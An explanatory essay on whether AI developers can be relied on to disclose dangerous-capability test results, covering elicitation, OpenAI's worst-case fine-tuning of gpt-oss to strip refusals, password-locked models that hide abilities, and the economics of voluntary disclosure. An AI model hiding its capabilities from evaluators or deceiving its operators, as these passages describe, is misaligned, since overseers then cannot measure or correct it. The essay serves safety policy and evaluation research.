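# Relying on AI developers to disclose dangerous capability findings: the case for and against

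## What does it mean to rely on developers to report what their tests reveal?

In AI safety, self-disclosure means a developer reports what it found when it tested a model for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer may report to the public, to a government, or to the people who would have to defend against the harm. For the most advanced models, this is often the only way anyone outside the company learns of a danger before the model's release.

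In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of large technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws first.

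Nobody outside Anthropic had the model until Anthropic shared it. If its staff had skipped the tests, or had run them and kept quiet, the makers of those operating systems would probably have learned of the ability only when another developer or an attacker reached it.

### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could substantially help cause severe harm. The policy proposal *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes its examples from a US executive order of October 2023: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions too vague. If a definition is vague, a company afraid of liability may report everything it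 has, while one unsure of its legal protection may report very little.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model can do one of these things. For biological weapons, developers have run "uplift trials", which measure how much access to a model helps novices, and have tested how far a model can automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic did both with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company policies last revised in December 2025.

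A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not bring it out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompting, giving the model tools, or training it further. When a model refuses a question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, so they often use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. A worst-case test goes further and tries to reach the highest level of harmful ability that a capable attacker could get from the model. The result can differ considerably from what ordinary users see. For example, OpenAI judged that its deep research model was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. That judgment applied to the model before OpenAI added safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and similar measures that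 stop a released model from giving harmful help.

Developers decide which results matter by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a government says stronger precautions are needed. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background in creating a known threat. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a "High" model, and for a "Critical" model it also requires them during development. A developer publishes such rules in a safety framework, its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. It reports a particular model's test results and safeguards in a system card, usually published at release.

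The usefulness of a warning also depends on how the company releases its models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasted OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their models closed, offering them only through their own services, with Meta and EleutherAI, which published the weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and can remove its safeguards in the process. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model can still restrict access to it. It can't do that after publishing the weights, so a warning about an open-weight model has to come before release to be of much use.

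### Five steps, all of them necessary

As a safeguard, self-disclosure works only if five things happen in order.

1. The developer tests hard enough. Weak elicitation produces a reassuring score whether or not the model is safe. Of the twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven include an intention to elicit full capabilities.

2. The developer recognises the danger. Somebody inside the company has to decide that a result is serious. Nine of the same twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds to guide that decision, and in each case the company wrote the thresholds that it applies to itself.

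3. The developer tells someone. Google DeepMind, for one, says in its framework that it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this 50 percent for sharing results with relevant parties, on the ground that the content stays at the company's discretion and that the company makes no commitment to give the public its evaluation reports.

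4. The recipient can act. An agency must be able to check the claim, and must have the authority and staff to respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that the US government had no adequate clearing house for such reports. Nor was it obvious which agency would own a problem such as a model that deceives its operators.

5. Defences are in place before the capability spreads. The interval between defenders learning of a capability and its becoming widely available is the preparation time. It lasts only while attackers either do not know of the capability or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Theft of the weights can end it, and so can an open-weight release or a second developer catching up.

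A failure at any one of these steps is enough to leave defenders unprepared. For example, a developer might run excellent tests but not share the results, or report promptly to an agency where nobody can interpret the report. Even fairly reliable steps can make an unreliable process. If each had a 90 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59 percent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and the steps are probably not independent, because one company carries out the first three. A company that would rather not find a problem may for that reason test lightly, interpret its results generously and report late.

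Failures at the first three steps are also hard for outsiders to detect. When a developer reports nothing alarming, the model may be harmless, the tests may have been poor, or the company may have withheld an alarming finding. A government that relies on self-disclosure alone cannot tell these cases apart.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* includes a hypothetical example in which a company finds, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells a government coordinator, who passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, and federal agencies then use the model to find flaws for repair. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves little. The example is a useful picture of the scheme at its best,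 but its success depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that the government has already built the testing capacity CISA needs to verify the finding, which the proposal was asking Congress to fund. The other is that defenders have a year to prepare before the attack.

### Who needs to be told

The third step doesn't specify whom the developer should tell, which depends on the finding. Suppose a company learns that its model can break into a common operating system. The people who maintain that system need the exact flaw and a way to reproduce it. Officials don't need most of that detail, but they need to know how strong the ability is, how the company measured it and whether other models are likely to have it. The public has a claim to know that the danger exists and what the company is doing about it, but publishing the details meant for the maintainers would show attackers how to exploit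 the flaw.

Defenders here are those who can reduce the harm, including software maintainers, security firms, companies that synthesise DNA to order, government agencies responsible for specific risks, and other AI developers. The case for telling them first comes from computer security, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* applies the same sequence to AI models, to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes widely known.

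Unlike software companies, governments can order tests of similar models, warn allies, tighten export controls, or press a developer to guard its weights better. Kolt and colleagues would therefore give governments the most information, including commercially sensitive details of current and planned training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive only the information about risks and safeguards, and other developers would get even that only if they contributed information of their own. Officials would need tight information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and Kolt and colleagues concede that governments would have to build up much of this.

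*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who carry out reviews inside AI companies, argues that if nothing from such a review is published, outsiders cannot judge its scope or quality, and the developer faces no public pressure to deal with serious concerns. The paper also grants that confidentiality may make companies more willing to let reviewers in. The same tension appears when a company reports on itself. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) withheld the details of most of the flaws they had found, because more than 99 percent were still unrepaired, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Withholding the details was surely right for the defenders, but it meant the public had to take a good deal on trust.

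### From promises to a duty and back

The present arrangement grew out of voluntary promises. In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers agreed to a set of commitments with the White House, which OpenAI published in *Moving AI governance forward*. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They also promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to publish reports that included their dangerous-capability evaluations, so far as these were "responsible to publicly disclose". The promise to publish applied to significant public releases, so it did not cover models that a company used only internally.

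A legal duty followed within months, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to give the federal government their red-team results on an ongoing basis. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until the government issued guidance on how to test, companies had to hand over the results of any relevant testing they had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influence operations and self-replication. In that first phase, the order dealt with the third step and left the first largely to the companies.

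The administration began implementing the requirement in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence (Newsday, 2024). Some lawyers doubted that the act could support the requirement, since officials had previously used the relevant provision only for limited surveys of the defence industry. In September, after a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and hostile to innovation.

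Meanwhile, companies continued to make voluntary commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. They promised to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below it. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits them to public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They agreed to share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Four more companies signed later. The first safety framework had appeared in September 2023, following an approach proposed by METR, an organisation that tests AI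 systems. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

Some legal duties have since returned, notably in California and the European Union. In June 2026, Trump signed a new order inviting developers to let the government examine certain models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this scheme as voluntary.

### The case for and against, in brief

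The argument for relying on developers starts with their knowledge of the model and access to it. The company that trained a model has the weights, the helpful-only version and the people who know how the model behaves. It can run a test halfway through training, months before anyone else could, and restrict access the same day. It can also limit hazardous details to a few people, whereas each additional tester could leak them. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, lists secure facilities for outside audits as something still to be developed, partly because audits must not become an opportunity to steal the model.

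The argument against relying on developers is that a company has a stake in the results of its own tests. A serious finding can delay a release, oblige the company to build expensive safeguards and attract regulators. The same company chooses how hard to test, where to set the threshold and how to describe the result. Even if nobody lies, a team short of time can miss a dangerous capability because it stops looking once the score seems acceptable.

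These arguments apply to different stages of the process. Speed and secrecy are advantages once a company has a finding and intends to report it. The objection applies earlier, when there will be no finding unless the company looks for one. The developer's superior knowledge doesn't answer this objection, because the worry is about how the developer will use that knowledge. How much weight the objection deserves therefore depends on whether anyone else could run the same tests.

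## Why can so few organisations run worst-case tests?

Most organisations can't run worst-case tests, partly because they lack the money and at least as much because they lack the developer's permission. Only the developer can run a full worst-case test on a closed model, unless it gives others access. Anyone with enough money and skill can run one on an open-weight model, but only after the developer has published the weights and can no longer take them back.

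### What the test needs

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, consider this inadequate because an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, retrained it, it scored above their human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

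A worst-case test therefore has two stages: removing the model's refusals and then strengthening its harmful ability. The table lists what the test requires and how much of that an outsider is likely to have.

| What the test needs | What it is for | What an outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted access to the model | Measuring ability without refusals, filters or usage limits in the way | For a closed model, whatever the developer grants; for an open-weight model, everything, after release |
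| The ability to retrain it | Removing refusals and strengthening the harmful ability | The same |
| A training system | Retraining a large model without damaging its other abilities | Public tools, but not a frontier developer's own system |
| Specialist data | Giving the model relevant problems to practise on | Some public collections; the rest takes experts to build |
| Computing power | Running the training and the tests | Rented chips, at a cost that can reach millions of dollars |
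| Domain experts | Writing questions, judging answers and setting a human baseline | Often as much as the developer has |

Of the resources that worst-case tests need, outsiders are best placed to provide domain experts. OpenAI itself got much of its biology expertise from other organisations. It wrote test questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, and arranged further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks from new technology.

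Retraining is much harder to replace, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a tester can miss without it. The researchers trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then retrained the locked models without using the password to see how much of the hidden ability came back.

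On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When many of the examples were wrong, the models recovered less, however many the researchers used, which shows why expert data matters. The models were small and the researchers had hidden the abilities on purpose, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that a tester who can only type prompts may miss an ability that a little training would bring out.

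### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had all six resources when it prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker, using the larger of the model's two versions.

They assumed an attacker with technical skill and good equipment, who could collect data on harmful subjects and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. This suggests that the attacker's main handicap was know-how, though the comparison is rough because it leaves out the staff, data and earlier experiments that a developer also pays for.

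The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the researchers thought the model was far from a high level there. They retrained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for successful answers. They did this on the same internal system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. For biology, it also trained with specialist material and a web browser, and for cybersecurity it practised on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text.

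Refusals fell to nearly 0 percent, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers compared it with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both domains. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one, a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), where it scored one point higher. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when R1 had a web browser.

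The retraining achieved very little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers tried several other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, but none added more than four percentage points. Most failures had little to do with hacking and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working.

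OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached "High" in either domain. Outside experts, including the testing organisation METR, had commented on the method. OpenAI then released the weights. Both open-weight and closed models have since become far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still a useful example of how to do such a test.

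The researchers acknowledge that they retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those three. This error was on the cautious side for OpenAI's decision, because if the other models were more dangerous than they looked, gpt-oss added even less to the existing danger. It also means the study gives only a minimum estimate of the danger from the other models.

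The answer also depended on timing. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI relied on their scores when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. This reasoning can fail if every developer uses it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They recommend judging the absolute level of danger as well.

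### A narrower test in 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published its own test when it announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. During development, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, and it removed security-related material from two stages of training before the release. To measure the effect, the company tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81 percent.

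Few companies publish such a comparison, and Moonshot deserves credit for one that makes its own precaution look weak. But it isn't a worst-case test of the kind OpenAI ran. Moonshot compared two versions it had trained itself, which doesn't measure how well an attacker could train the missing skills back into the released version. The 90.5 percent figure gives some idea of what an attacker might regain, but an attacker might exceed it by training the model on hacking far more heavily than Moonshot did.

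Like OpenAI, Moonshot defended its release partly by comparing its model with others. It said it did not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and its model remained behind the best closed ones. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also measured a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 percent on the same test. If that figure is right, the release did not raise the highest level of hacking ability available to attackers. Still, 81 percent is a high score for a model that anyone can retrain.

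Moonshot immediately offered the model through its own services and promised to release the weights by November 4. Maier pointed out that until then nobody outside the company could check its figures.

### Could anyone else do it?

Many organisations can run worst-case tests on open-weight models. Once the weights are published, a university, a security firm or a government agency can retrain them as it likes. The first stage is fairly easy, and people have repeatedly published "uncensored" versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. The second stage costs more, but many governments and large companies can afford a seven-figure computing bill.

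When a developer releases a model's weights, attackers get them on the same day as outside testers, so a laboratory that needs two months for its tests will report a danger that attackers could already have exploited for two months. The laboratory can still warn defenders and influence the next release. Outsiders would need the developer's agreement to test any earlier.

Even an agency with biologists, money and secure computers can't retrain a closed model, because it doesn't have a copy. It can try clever prompts through the public service, but the developer's safeguards may block the questions it needs to ask.

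Two government bodies have already shown they can do much of the work. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

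Both agencies had the staff and the tests, but what they could measure depended on their access to each model. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they tested the American closed models with the public versions' system-level safeguards switched off. An outsider would normally need the developer's help to do that. The agencies could run only some of the tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its overall estimate was less certain.

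A government with access to a model's weights would still need effective training techniques. Wallace and colleagues used what they describe as OpenAI's most effective internal ones, and a government would have to build or borrow something similar. If its training system were worse than a serious attacker's, its results would understate what the attacker could do. Well-funded state bodies could therefore do much of a worst-case test if developers gave them access, though perhaps not quite all of it.

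### Why even the developer finds only a minimum

Even a developer with every resource can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better method might still bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one public test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, common programming errors that let an attacker write data where it does not belong. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and the model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times. Nobody had retrained the model, so an attacker using the ordinary service could in principle have made the same improvement.

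OpenAI's study was much more thorough than that first test, but Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why it may also have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing work among several AI agents. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

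Kimi K3's later history suggests that the scale of the training matters too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, spread over hundreds of subject areas. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, as Constantin reports. The further-trained version that kept the security material solved 90.5 percent.

This looks different from the gpt-oss study, where extra training in hacking hardly helped. Perhaps gpt-oss failed mostly because of poor general competence, which Moonshot's broad training improved but a few hundred hacking puzzles would not. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if this explanation is right, a test that assumes an attacker with a few million dollars may badly underestimate what a rival company or a state could get from the same weights.

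How much a developer can learn also depends on which danger it is testing for. Greenblatt and colleagues found that retraining may be unreliable without good examples, which could be unavailable once a model is better than the human experts who would write them. They also found that reinforcement learning often still works if the testers can recognise a good answer. In cybersecurity they usually can, because an attack on a program either succeeds or fails. This is harder in biology, because nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model would succeed in making a weapon. Testers instead use substitutes such as questions about laboratory procedures, and a good score on those may be a poor guide to the real task.

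A developer therefore has to decide when to stop looking. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025) say testers should aim for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with comparable effort. Some way of improving the score will always remain, however, so they see "no clear boundary" on how much work to do. A developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of resources. They leave the right amount of effort as an open question.

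Their standard is sensible for a closed model, since the developer can test again when somebody invents a better method and tighten its safeguards if the result is worse. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because the developer has to guess before release how much effort attackers will make over the following years, with methods that may not exist yet.

It also leaves much to the company's judgment. One developer might stop testing after a week and another after three months, and both could truthfully report that they had found no dangerous capability.

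## Do firms report their own bad test results?

Firms report bad results fairly reliably when outsiders know that a test took place and the firm needs something from whoever receives the report, such as permission to sell a drug. When either condition is missing, firms often don't report bad results. A well-known economic argument predicts that firms will be much more open than this, but it fails in ways that matter for AI.

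### Why silence can give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller with checkable information will reveal it, even when it is unfavourable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that may hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside but knows the seller has counted the apples. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

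The same reasoning applies to dangers. Suppose a test rates severity from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and customers and regulators treat a firm worse the higher they believe its score to be. If no firm reports, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so firms that scored 1 to 5 would do better to publish. Once those firms publish, outsiders know the silent firms scored 6 to 10 and assume an 8, which gives firms that scored 6 or 7 a reason to publish too.

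| Scores still unreported | What outsiders assume about a silent firm | Who then reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody, but outsiders now know the score |

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI developers, a law against lying would be enough, and governments would not need to require reports. But it works only if outsiders know that the firm has a result, reporting costs next to nothing, and outsiders can check what the firm reports.

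### Where the argument breaks down

In practice, many sellers keep quiet. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list why unravelling fails as the first theoretical question they set out to answer.

Firms can withhold bad results partly because outsiders often don't know whether they have anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. If some managers have no forecast, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has none or is withholding a bad one.

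In the severity example, suppose that half of all firms have no test result. Outsiders have no reason to think these firms are better or worse than average, so their expected severity is 5.5. Of the firms that do have a result, those with scores of 1 to 6 report and those with 7 to 10 keep quiet. Out of every 100 firms, the silent ones are then:

- 50 firms with no result, with an average severity of 5.5
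- 20 firms hiding a score of 7 to 10, with an average severity of 8.5

The average across all 70 is (50 × 5.5 + 20 × 8.5) ÷ 70, or about 6.4. A firm with a 6 still gains by reporting, because outsiders would otherwise assume a 6.4. A firm with a 7 would look worse if it reported, so it stays silent, as do firms with an 8, 9 or 10. The process stops there, and the most serious findings all stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that such firms can "ride on the coattails" of firms that do not know their own risk.

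The outcome depends heavily on how many firms outsiders believe have tested. If they believe 90 percent have a result, they estimate a silent firm's score at 8.1, and only firms with a 9 or a 10 stay quiet. Publishing only the fact that a test took place can therefore help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators would name the developer and give the purpose and dates of their review, but publish no findings. The paper's objection is that outsiders would learn nothing about what the evaluators found. They might still learn a little if the developer never announced good news.

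Outsiders usually know that the largest AI developers have done some testing, because the companies promise it in their safety frameworks. But outsiders can't tell whether a company tested hard enough to find anything serious, so Dye's problem remains in a slightly different form.

The process can also stop if reporting itself harms a firm. Suppose everyone knows that every firm has a test result, but reporting it does a firm as much harm as being thought two points worse. A firm that reports a 6 is then as badly off as if outsiders thought it had scored 8. If it says nothing, outsiders group it with the other silent firms, whose scores run from 6 to 10 and average 8. It gains nothing by reporting, so all findings of 6 and above remain hidden even though nobody doubts that the tests took place.

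The last condition, that outsiders can check a report, is probably the hardest to meet for AI. Grossman limited this part of his argument to claims that a third party can verify cheaply, such as the weight of a diamond, and contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. In a Stanford lecture on the theory, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith likewise assumes that a firm which discloses does so truthfully, for example because an auditor certifies the information. Without such a check, a firm with an 8 could report a 2.

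Unravelling, in which some firms' disclosures put pressure on silent firms to disclose too, starts when firms with mild results prove that their results are mild. An AI developer can prove that its model finds software flaws by producing the flaws, but no test can prove that a model lacks this ability. Outsiders therefore have the least reason to believe the reassuring reports, which are the ones needed to start unravelling.

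A firm that chooses its own test can also mislead people without lying. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) modelled sellers who decide how to test and whether to publish the results. They found that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate the market, and that an authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer that says its model did not reach the company's own threshold is reporting a pass/fail result of this kind.

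### Does a duty to report make firms test less?

The best argument against a legal duty to report, and so for leaving disclosure voluntary, is that firms may respond by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the paradoxical result that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes to clear itself. A well-enforced duty removes this pressure, because buyers can then assume that a silent seller has no result to report.

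Their model treats testing as free. Polinsky and Shavell added a cost that varies from firm to firm. With that cost, a duty to report results can affect whether firms test, as the severity example shows. When reporting is voluntary and half of firms test, outsiders rate a firm with no published result at 6.4. A firm that tests can publish any result from 1 to 6 and withhold anything higher, which gives it an average rating of about 4.6. Testing therefore lowers its expected rating by about 1.7 points. If the law requires firms to report every result, a firm can expect an average rating of 5.5 whether or not it tests, so it gains nothing by paying for the test.

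In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm gains from testing even if it must disclose the results, because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But it always gains more when disclosure is voluntary, so more firms test. They conclude that either system can be better for society, depending on the circumstances.

This argument is serious for consumer products, but it supports voluntary reporting of dangerous capabilities less than it first appears to. The benefit that Polinsky and Shavell find in voluntary disclosure comes entirely from good news: more firms test, some discover that their products are safer than average, and consumers buy more of those products. Firms still hide the bad news, which is what defenders need. In the example, when half of firms test, none voluntarily reports a finding of 7 or above. If a duty to report cut the share of firms testing to a tenth,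 about 4 firms in every 100 would still report such a finding. If 90 percent of firms tested under voluntary reporting, they would disclose the 7s and 8s but hide the 9s and 10s.

This comparison leaves out a benefit of extra testing. A developer that discovers a danger may strengthen its safeguards or delay a release without telling anyone, and it can't do so if it never looked. A badly designed duty could deprive the public of that private caution. But this caution does little for a software maintainer who will face a similar model from another company a few months later.

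The usual reply is to require the test as well as the report. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would remove the problem if governments could regulate testing perfectly. They doubt governments can, because regulators know too little about what a firm could usefully find out. They give two examples from American safety rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

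A rule for AI would face the same difficulty, only worse. A law can require a company to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, but it can't easily specify how much retraining, expert time and ingenuity the company must put into the test. A firm that would rather not know the answer could comply by running a weak test.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that may be caught and fined for hiding test results. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from testing, and the best policy does not always eliminate selective reporting. This is less of a problem if the authority can also see whether the firm tested properly, which requires access to the testing as well as the final report.

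Drug regulation shows that companies can be late in completing required tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs and devices on condition that the manufacturer carries out further studies. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports an analysis of FDA data that found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. But RAPS's *Study*, a 2026 news item from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes research which found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true, since a study can finish late. A delay of some years may be tolerable for a drug already on the market, but a dangerous-capability evaluation finished years after a model's release would be nearly useless as a warning.

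### What an AI developer stands to gain or lose

These theories assume that a high severity score is simply bad news for the firm. But an AI model that can break into software is also impressive. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, a company may gain some reputation by announcing a dangerous capability.

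A developer has much less to gain by announcing that its safeguards are poor than by announcing what its models can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to share the results of stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards or weak internal safety practices. Companies are therefore likely to be more forthcoming about their models' capabilities than about their own failure to control them.

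Competition gives laboratories a reason to withhold even impressive findings. In Ding's model, a laboratory has proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders use the warning to reduce the risk of an accident. A rival also sees it, infers that the laboratory may have made technical progress, and decides whether to speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when the rival speeds up, so it has more reason to stay silent. The most advanced laboratories therefore report least often, even though defenders would most like to hear about their findings.

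Some evidence suggests that AI companies respond to such signals. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough. That was a mathematical race, not a safety warning, but it suggests that rivals can react quickly to news of progress. Ding says that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

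Paying or praising companies for their warnings is only a partial answer. Ding works through an example with invented numbers, in which each laboratory already has evidence of a hazard:

| Arrangement in Ding's example | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, moderate reward | 18% | 28% | 61% |
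| Public warnings, large reward | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Public warnings plus a confidential channel, moderate reward | 31% | 33% | 8% |

With the large reward, more laboratories report, but the rival always speeds up, and the risk of an accident ends up higher than if nobody could issue warnings. A confidential channel to defenders lets an advanced laboratory report without alerting its rival. With this channel, accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with public warnings alone, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders.

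The percentages mean little because Ding chose the inputs to illustrate the model. The case for a confidential channel also depends on the channel not leaking, which is a strong assumption when the recipients include competing technology firms. But the model gives a good reason to separate a report to defenders from a public announcement.

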